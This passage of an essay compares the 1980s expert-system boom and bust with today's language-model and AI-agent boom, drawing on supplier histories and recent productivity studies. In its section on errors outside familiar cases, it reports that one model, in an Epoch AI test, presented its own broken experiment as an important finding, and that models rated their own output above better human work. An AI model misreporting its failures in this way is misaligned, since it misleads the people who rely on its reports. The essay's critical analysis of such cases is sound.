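|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (1979) | ART | $20–30 million a year at its height | Moved into customer-support software |
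| IntelliCorp (1980) | KEE | $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year | Agreed to a $34 million sale in 1991, which fell through |
| Teknowledge (1981) | M.1 for microcomputers, S.1 for workstations | $14 million in 1988, with a loss of $10 million | Merged with American Cimflex, which also had financial problems |
| Carnegie Group (1983) | Knowledge Craft | More than $30 million a year at its height | Sold to the British company Logica in 1998 |

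All four also sold their staff's time. In the last six months of 1985, services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. Custom work made up 90 per cent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986. Customers needed the help because the shells were too complicated for most computing departments. But services were a less attractive business than software, because a consultancy has to hire more people to do more work, while an extra copy of a shell costs almost nothing to make.

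The founders do not always remember financial details reliably. Mark Fox, who ran Carnegie Group for a time, told the Computer History Museum meeting that the company sold for about $15 million, but Phillips gives $35 million. Fox also remembered restoring it to profit within about nine months of taking over, while Phillips cites a Harvard Business School case in which the company had never made a profit by 1989.

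### Forecasts and sales

Early sales made demand look much stronger than it was. Inference launched ART in 1984 and within a few months was taking in about $1 million a month, according to Brad Allen, who helped build ART. Allen later called this an illusion because the buyers were all early adopters. Many were research groups that wanted to try the technology.

A one-off sale to a research group brings in little later income. A supplier charging $60,000 a copy needs 200 buyers to take in $12 million in a year. If it finds no new buyers the next year, it collects only maintenance fees, which for business software were typically about 15 per cent of the price. Its revenue then falls by 85 per cent, to $1.8 million, even if every customer is satisfied.

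Government money added to the illusion. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded a large part of the AI market, directly and through aerospace contractors, but began cutting back in the late 1980s. Phillips thinks the suppliers had come to depend on this money and found it hard to switch to purely commercial customers.

Forecasters expected the growth to continue. In 1986 their estimates of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in *Financial World* magazine, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Actual revenue was about $400 million, so the lowest forecast was five times the actual figure and the highest was 30 times. For expert systems alone, sales were $74 million in 1985 and the forecast for 1990 was $800 million, which required growth of 61 per cent a year.

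These totals are rough, since Phillips found that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year. They also depend on what the compilers counted. The Butler Cox Foundation's lowest estimate of American spending on expert systems in 1986 was $400 million, more than five times the sales figure for 1985. One year's growth is unlikely to explain that difference. The foundation's figure probably includes what companies spent on their own staff. If so, most of the money never reached the suppliers.

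Some advisers had foreseen the problems. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a market-research report for computer users, found few practical applications and attributed most of the excitement to the media. It warned that the systems tended to fail near the edges of their narrow fields, and that users might not know when they weren't working. It also warned that the systems needed excessive maintenance and would be expensive in both machines and people.

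Investors were less cautious. When Teknowledge went public in March 1986, its shares sold for $13, or 81 times annual earnings per share. At a more ordinary multiple of 16, earnings would have had to grow about fivefold to keep the share price at $13. Without that growth, shareholders could lose most of their money even if the company's customers were doing well.

### The cost of filling a shell

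Senator argues that selling shells was never a viable business, because the main cost of an expert system was acquiring the knowledge and putting it into rules. Feigenbaum came to a similar view and told the Computer History Museum meeting, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." In 1987 he had asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan what message to take home about expert systems, and the head replied that it was too hard to get the knowledge.

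This limited what suppliers could achieve by cutting prices. In the earlier example, a free shell would reduce the company's total cost by only about 5 per cent, so it would persuade few new customers to start a project. But customers who had already decided to build a system still had good reason to choose a cheaper shell. Teknowledge's M.1 cost $12,000, a fifth of the price of KEE, and by 1988 it was losing sales to VP-Expert, which cost $99. NASA, one of Inference's first customers, wrote its own version of ART, called CLIPS, and offered it to others at a low price.

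Thomas Haigh, the historian who wrote the Communications of the ACM column, puts more weight on the buyers' lack of skills. Buyers had bought software to automate expertise, then found they had to hire scarce new experts to maintain it. Doug Lenat, who advised the supplier Inference, recalled that customers usually began by turning off ART's advanced features because they did not understand them. Denny Brown of Teknowledge, another supplier, said his company's successful projects had needed Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

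Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas in university and industrial laboratories, and start-ups with academic connections sold both. Yet database companies such as Oracle thrived. The comparison rules out some easy explanations for the failure of expert-system suppliers, such as that academics cannot found successful software companies.

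Difficulty alone does not explain the contrast, however. Peter Friedland, a founder of IntelliCorp, pointed out that companies spent several times the price of SAP's business software getting it to work. But SAP's customers all had accounts and orders to process. Database customers already had records to store, and McCune noted that the new products replaced systems every company was using. A shell came without rules, and a company that had added rules for one task had to gather new knowledge for the next.

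Suppliers that included knowledge in their products also struggled, which suggests that empty shells were not the main problem. Palladian Software built the expertise of MIT business professors into its Financial Advisor, which it sold from 1985 for $95,000. It raised more than $20 million from investors, but its yearly revenue probably never exceeded $3 million, and it closed in 1989. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial-planning program called PlanPower. Its revenue fell from more than $8 million a year to $2 million in a day when its main customer, Travelers Insurance, withdrew because of changes in American tax law.

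Neuron Data, by contrast, sold a shell with no built-in knowledge and survived, eventually gaining more than 10,000 licensees. Its product, Nexpert, ran on ordinary microcomputers and workstations, whereas the programs from Palladian and Applied Expert Systems at first needed Lisp machines. Three companies are too few to be sure, but their histories suggest that the choice of computer mattered at least as much as whether the shell came with knowledge.

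### The end of the Lisp machine

Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of MIT, competed with Xerox and Texas Instruments to sell Lisp machines. The hardware labeled every item in memory by data type, such as whole number or decimal, which made errors easier to trace. An ordinary computer could keep the same labels in software, but that slowed it down. Several veterans at the Computer History Museum meeting said that nothing since had matched these machines for writing programs.

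Buyers paid about $100,000 for a Lisp machine, but its speed advantage over general workstations was shrinking. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as a workstation. If the workstation's speed doubles every 18 months and the Lisp machine does not improve, the workstation catches up in three years. Lisp machine makers could design faster processors, but they had few customers to pay for the work. A $20 million design would add $10,000 to the cost of each machine if the company sold 2,000 of them, and $100 if it sold 200,000. Makers of general workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, had many more customers.

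Herb Schorr of IBM recalled that Texas Instruments wanted IBM to help sell its Lisp machine, the Explorer. Schorr asked for measurements showing that it outperformed a Sun workstation, and nobody could supply any. His programmers also knew COBOL rather than Lisp. Reid Smith had trouble delivering expert systems at Schlumberger, which worked in about 150 countries. Many of its sites had no local network and nobody who could look after a Lisp machine. The company's expert systems spread widely only after programmers had rewritten them for ordinary computers.

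Software suppliers suffered too, because their products tied customers to this hardware. Palladian charged $136,000 for a manufacturing planner called the Operations Advisor, and in 1987 sold the product to Carnegie Group for $30,000. Carnegie Group moved it to an ordinary microcomputer and cut the price to $4,000. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985, before its main rivals, that it was leaving Lisp, but still lost $10 million in 1988.

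### Rules inside other products

Ordinary software companies could also copy the inference engine. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees attended his day-long tutorial in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could put an inference engine in their own database and did not need the specialist suppliers. Senator confirms that Oracle and other database companies later added rule processing. Customers who already had the database then had little reason to pay $60,000 for a separate product, especially one that needed extra programming to reach the same records.

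Demand for rule-based software continued in a simpler form. Paul Harmon, who had published a newsletter on the industry, described how banks and government agencies later bought "business rules" software to apply the procedures in their manuals. Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules. Many of the suppliers were old expert-system companies. Their customers had already written the procedures down, which removed most of the cost of interviewing experts.

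### Weighing the explanations

Senator thinks buyers came to see expert systems as a failed technology because they were brittle, expensive and poorly connected to other systems. A brittle program gives unreliable answers at or beyond the limits of its rules. Brittleness helps explain why ambitious projects disappointed, but a user could limit the damage by choosing a narrow task and leaving unusual cases to staff, as American Express did at first.

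Integration explains more, because it accounts for some of the successes as well as the failures. Aion and the Artificial Intelligence Corporation sold shells for the mainframes that large companies already used. They merged as Trinzic, which another software company bought for $240 million, according to Burt Grad, who chaired the Computer History Museum meeting. That was far more than anyone paid for Carnegie Group, but Trinzic had also moved into data warehousing by then, so expert systems don't account for the whole price.

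Many veterans blamed management. IntelliCorp had five chief executives, and Fox said he dismissed Carnegie Group's chief executive for being unable to stop spending. Mistakes like these can explain why one company did worse than another, but not why the whole market shrank. Harmon pointed out that the suppliers of microcomputer and mainframe shells were not academics, yet their market faded at about the same time.

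Harmon thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. The founders present disagreed strongly, but they had spent years on the technology and had a reason to prefer explanations in which better managers or tools would have saved it. Harmon's view fits the sales figures better. It is also compatible with Haigh's and Senator's views, since scarce skills and expensive knowledge would both reduce the number of tasks worth automating.

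### Sales figures and users' savings

The market's collapse is poor evidence that the expert systems already in use had failed. Suppliers' revenue measures new purchases, and a company may use a working system for years without buying anything more. Friedland said IntelliCorp lost business to its own customers, because those that found expert systems important set up in-house groups to build them.

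The suppliers' collapse is evidence that the average trial did not pay off, since more companies would have returned to buy more copies if most first projects had. Lenat blamed the suppliers for training people too quickly, saying that those people then built poor systems that put their employers off the technology. But most trials never became working systems, so we can learn little from their failure about the minority that did.

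A supplier's success is also a poor guide to whether its customers profited. A former Neuron Data employee told Phillips that customers had built "cool" applications with Nexpert but never put any into use. That is probably an exaggeration, since Nexpert had thousands of users, but the company received its licence fees whether or not customers used what they built.

Brown told the Computer History Museum meeting that a Teknowledge system for the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble had returned twice its cost in two years, and that the figure had passed an audit. Teknowledge also worked on a system for GMAC, probably the one that Hutson called ANALYST. Shortly before testing began, a dealer's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. The team ran the unfinished program on the dealer's old accounts, and it detected signs of trouble in those from about a year before the bankruptcy.

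Brown counted this as a twofold return before the system was in use. That overstates the return, because GMAC had already lost the money, and a test on one known bankruptcy does not show how many sound dealers the program would have flagged. Still, GMAC valued the system enough to install it nationwide by the end of 1988, the year Teknowledge lost $10 million.

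## Which lessons apply to AI systems today

Senator compares the expert-system boom with the current one, which depends on large language models. These programs are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Companies also use them as AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or code editor.

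Senator sees a language model as another way to capture knowledge. The knowledge is extensive and easy to access, but nobody has checked all of it, and how the model stores it is hard to inspect. In the 1980s, enthusiasm ran ahead of careful analysis, and firms looked for problems to suit the technology. Senator thinks both could happen again on a far larger scale. Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, while corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024.

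Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, which is what happened to expert systems, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding dries up. In realism, the excitement fades slowly and the technology becomes one component among many. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism and does not rule out explosion. Senator deliberately leaves aside whether developers will stop language models from inventing facts and whether the models can reason. This omission weakens the comparison, because the answers affect how closely language models resemble expert systems.

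The strongest reply is that present systems learn from data, cover many tasks and keep improving, whereas XCON could only configure computers. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested language models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions. In over 17,000 evaluations by workers in those jobs, the models performed well and improved rapidly across a wide range of tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, also reports rapid gains in skills useful for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these skills are getting harder to measure.

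AI systems that are skilled at separate tasks are still some way from completing whole projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), an article about the same research, cites findings that AI fails at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects.

### Learning from records instead of interviews

The largest cost of many expert systems was finding out what experts knew. Language models have removed much of that cost for companies with good records. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a large American software company. The staff answered small businesses' technical questions by online chat, and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 model suggested replies.

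The assistant's supplier trained it on past conversations labelled with their results and gave extra weight to those handled by the best staff, so no knowledge engineer had to ask these staff how they worked. The best staff tended, for example, to ask more questions before proposing a solution, a habit that an expert might forget to mention in an interview.

The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It had few trainers, so people on the same team got access at different times. This let the researchers compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems each person solved per hour by 15 per cent, from a starting average of 1.97. New staff with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. They also kept some of the gain when a fault cut off the suggestions, so they seem to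 have learned from using the assistant.

General-purpose models also come with broad knowledge, so their suppliers avoid the problem of selling a shell with no knowledge in it. But a company still has to supply its own knowledge, and its records may not contain all of it. British Steel's expert had to imagine faults that had never happened, which no archive of past repairs would have contained. A company also has to know which of its recorded decisions were good, because a model trained on the approvals of lenient novices like GMAC's would be lenient too.

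### Faster chats and unsolved problems

The 15 per cent gain came almost entirely from speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average chat, which had lasted 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and that staff handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. In the value-per-case formula, this is labour saved with little or no change in the share of right decisions. The least skilled staff solved 30 per cent more problems per hour, while the most skilled staff's work fell slightly in quality.

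A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba distinguished speed from results even more clearly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support staff with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

Access to the suggestions cut the time staff needed to identify the problem by 8.2 per cent, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1 per cent, or 5.7 seconds. Staff averaged about 15 chats a day each, counting days off, so each saved less than a minute and a half a day. They used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so the effect in those chats was larger than the average. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, as 38 per cent did on average.

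The assistant lowered the ratings of the fifth of staff who had previously been rated highest, and led more of their customers to contact the company again. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted how these staff switched between simultaneous chats. A company that measured only average chat time would have missed this, and might have lost more from its best staff than it gained from shorter chats.

Both assistants used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so an assistant with a current model might solve more problems. To find out, a company would have to count repeat contacts as well as minutes.

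### More code, but not much more software

Expert systems usually handled a small part of someone's job, which limited how much they could raise total output. AI agents can take on more of the job, and programming is the clearest case. Coding assistants suggest code as a programmer types, while coding agents complete longer tasks with less supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or never, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

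| Change after adoption | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | No significant rise | No significant rise |

The extra code produced with agents was delayed in review. Reviews took longer, more of the changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. If reviewers can check 100 changes a week and programmers start submitting 123, the team still finishes only 100. If each change also takes 5 per cent longer to check, the team finishes about 95.

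A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a valuable gain. Chen and Stratton could rule out that agents raised completed work by more than 12 per cent, but not that they raised it by 10 per cent. At a firm with 500 engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, 10 per cent more work would be worth $10 million a year. The firms did not visibly save on wages, since the estimated effect of agents on total employment was close to zero, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent.

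### Code and progress at AI developers

The gap between output and results is widest at the companies that build the models. In July 2026 METR discussed a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared code as before AI. In an October securities filing, covered by the news site Infobae, Anthropic put the daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

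METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

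A 45-fold rise in code is compatible with a doubling of progress. If writing code had taken half of a researcher's time, doing it eight times faster would raise the researcher's overall output by 78 per cent, and doing it 45 times faster would raise it by 96 per cent. Even if writing code took no time, output would only double, because the researcher would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Some of the extra code may also be needlessly long, or serve projects that nobody would have taken on before.

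Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to the news site Decrypt, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He was speaking about a slightly later period and did not withdraw the October figures, so DeepMind may have begun to benefit only recently. Either way, the amount of code AI wrote was a poor guide to how much faster the company's models improved.

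### Errors outside familiar cases

An expert system became unreliable when a case fell outside its rules. When assessing a charge, Authorizer's Assistant could not use the shop's name or a customer's explanation that his wife had given birth early. A language model can read both, but it may judge them badly, and a thief can give it a convincing false explanation.

The software company's assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which staff had seldom met but which still appeared in the training data. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. This is a sensible way to limit errors, but a general-purpose model will often give a plausible answer anyway.

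The research group Epoch AI looked for such errors by giving models its staff's work and grading them by the standard it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted this experiment would have had the problem INPUT warned about in 1985, that users might not know when an expert system was not working.

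Meeting 65 per cent of the requirements does not save 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them. If a task takes a person eight hours, and checking and repairing the model's version takes five, the firm saves three hours. If checking and rep
airing takes nine, the firm loses an hour. Bank of America had a similar loss with its program for letters of credit.

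In November Epoch AI tested six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard, including the leaders on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But the models rated their own output above better work by people, so a firm cannot safely replace its reviewers with a model that checks its own work.

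Workers seem more satisfied with the AI output they get in their own jobs. In a survey by Epoch AI, respondents used 66 per cent of the output with minor revisions at most, and 27 per cent needed more extensive changes. This is probably because people choose which tasks to give to AI and avoid those where it has done poorly. In the survey, the amount of editing was not consistently related to the time saved.

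### Connecting the system to the work

At American Express, connecting a Lisp machine to the mainframe was harder than building the knowledge base. Customers don't need a special machine on their premises to use today's models, because an ordinary computer can reach the models over a network. Coding agents can also work directly with a company's existing files and tools.

Much of what remains is organisational. Chen and Stratton write that a firm buying an AI coding tool usually gathers information, gets security and legal approval, and runs a small pilot, which takes some firms much longer than others. The review bottleneck is also an integration problem, because the firms had sped up one stage of production without preparing the next.

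A system built into the software staff already use can still go unused. Alibaba put its system's suggestions in a box beside the normal chat, and staff could send one with a single click, but 18 per cent of those with access never did. Use rose steadily during the four weeks, so some of the non-users may have needed more time. Gill found that early expert systems were lost more because users did not accept them than because the technology failed, and a better model does not remove that risk.

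### Upkeep when the supplier owns the model

A company that uses a language model does not have to maintain thousands of rules, but it still has to keep the documents and instructions it gives the model up to date and check that the answers remain good when the supplier changes the model. Anthropic released eight upgrades in two of its model families between February and September 2026. If a firm tests each upgrade on 500 of its own cases and a person needs six minutes to check each answer, eight upgrades take 400 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $24,000. This is a small expense for a system that serves thousands of customers, but it could cancel the savings from a minor system.

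The firm also depends on the supplier to keep the model available. American Express, by contrast, owned its knowledge base and could run it for well over a decade, long after Inference had moved into other products. In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to measure what the model was worth to 297 developers, comparing them with 8,908 users of another Claude model, Opus 4.8.

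Most of the 297 developers switched to Opus 4.8 within a day, although it scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 4.3 points, so the true effect may have been zero. Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades and again found no significant rise.

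This is good news for a firm worried about losing a model, but merged changes are a weak measure of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 per cent were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. Developers who later upgraded were already getting 94.5 per cent of their changes merged, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 5.5 points. A better model might have produced code with fewer hidden faults, or let people attempt harder projects, without changing the merge rate.

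Training an AI assistant on the work of staff creates another maintenance problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best support staff followed the assistant's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their conversations. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from, whereas a company in the 1980s could interview its expert again.

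Nobody can yet say whether language-model systems will last longer than expert systems did. Gill found about a third of the early systems still thriving after five years, and most companies have not used AI agents for nearly that long.

### Finding a fair comparison

Firms in the 1980s often had no record of how well their staff worked before the expert system arrived. In 2026 researchers have a new difficulty because many people no longer want to work without AI.

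In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

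METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

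Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and doesn't change the rest, so it saves 15 of the 100 hours. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

One solution is to give everybody the same task. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adjusts an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the earlier Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI. The better model may have looked so much more useful here partly because the task had a clear score, unlike much of the work in Hua's study.

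Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its own technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that their assisted tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long by hand. METR treats this as an upper limit on their overall gain, because people also do work that AI does not help with. They may also take on tasks that were not worth doing before. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they produced. It gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display. If the display would have taken a week by hand, and the researcher would not otherwise have built it, AI has not saved the employer a week's pay.

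Failure rates need the same care as savings. Senator repeats a 2025 claim by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Senator does not say what counted as failure, which companies the project looked at or how long it gave the pilots to succeed. Those details could change what the figure means. A critic in 1987, for example, could have given expert systems a failure rate of 88 per cent by counting every unfinished project as a failure.

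Without these details, the 95 per cent figure is no basis for deciding whether to start a pilot. Even an accurate figure would not be enough to decide, because one success can pay for many cheap failures, as at Du Pont.

### Who keeps the gain

The makers of expert-system shells sold each customer a product once and then depended on finding new buyers. Suppliers of language models usually charge by subscription or usage, so a customer with a successful system keeps paying. In the earlier example of a system worth $500,000 a year for five years, the shell's supplier received $60,000, or 2.4 per cent of the benefit. A supplier that charged $60,000 every year would receive 12 per cent.

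The supplier would not keep all of that, because it has to pay for computing each time a language model answers, which the supplier of a shell did not. If computing took $40,000 of each $60,000, the supplier would have $100,000 left over the five years, or 4 per cent of the benefit, to pay its staff and develop the next model.

Senator points out that the hardware business has also changed. Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories. Some of the world's richest companies now make AI hardware, with Nvidia the most valuable, and they can spread the cost of a new design over far more customers than Symbolics could.

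Competition still limits what a model's supplier can charge. The developers in Hua's study replaced Fable 5 within a day, and after it returned they named it in 27 per cent of their pull requests, down from 82 per cent before the suspension. Their substitute also came from Anthropic, so the company kept them as customers. But if a rival's model is just as easy to switch to, a supplier can charge little more than the rival does, and most of the gain goes to the customer.

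The people whose knowledge goes into the system may benefit little from it. At the software company, the best support staff provided the most valuable training examples, but the assistant had almost no effect on their own productivity. Managers there estimated that bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical worker's pay. Less skilled staff may therefore have earned more with the assistant, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay.
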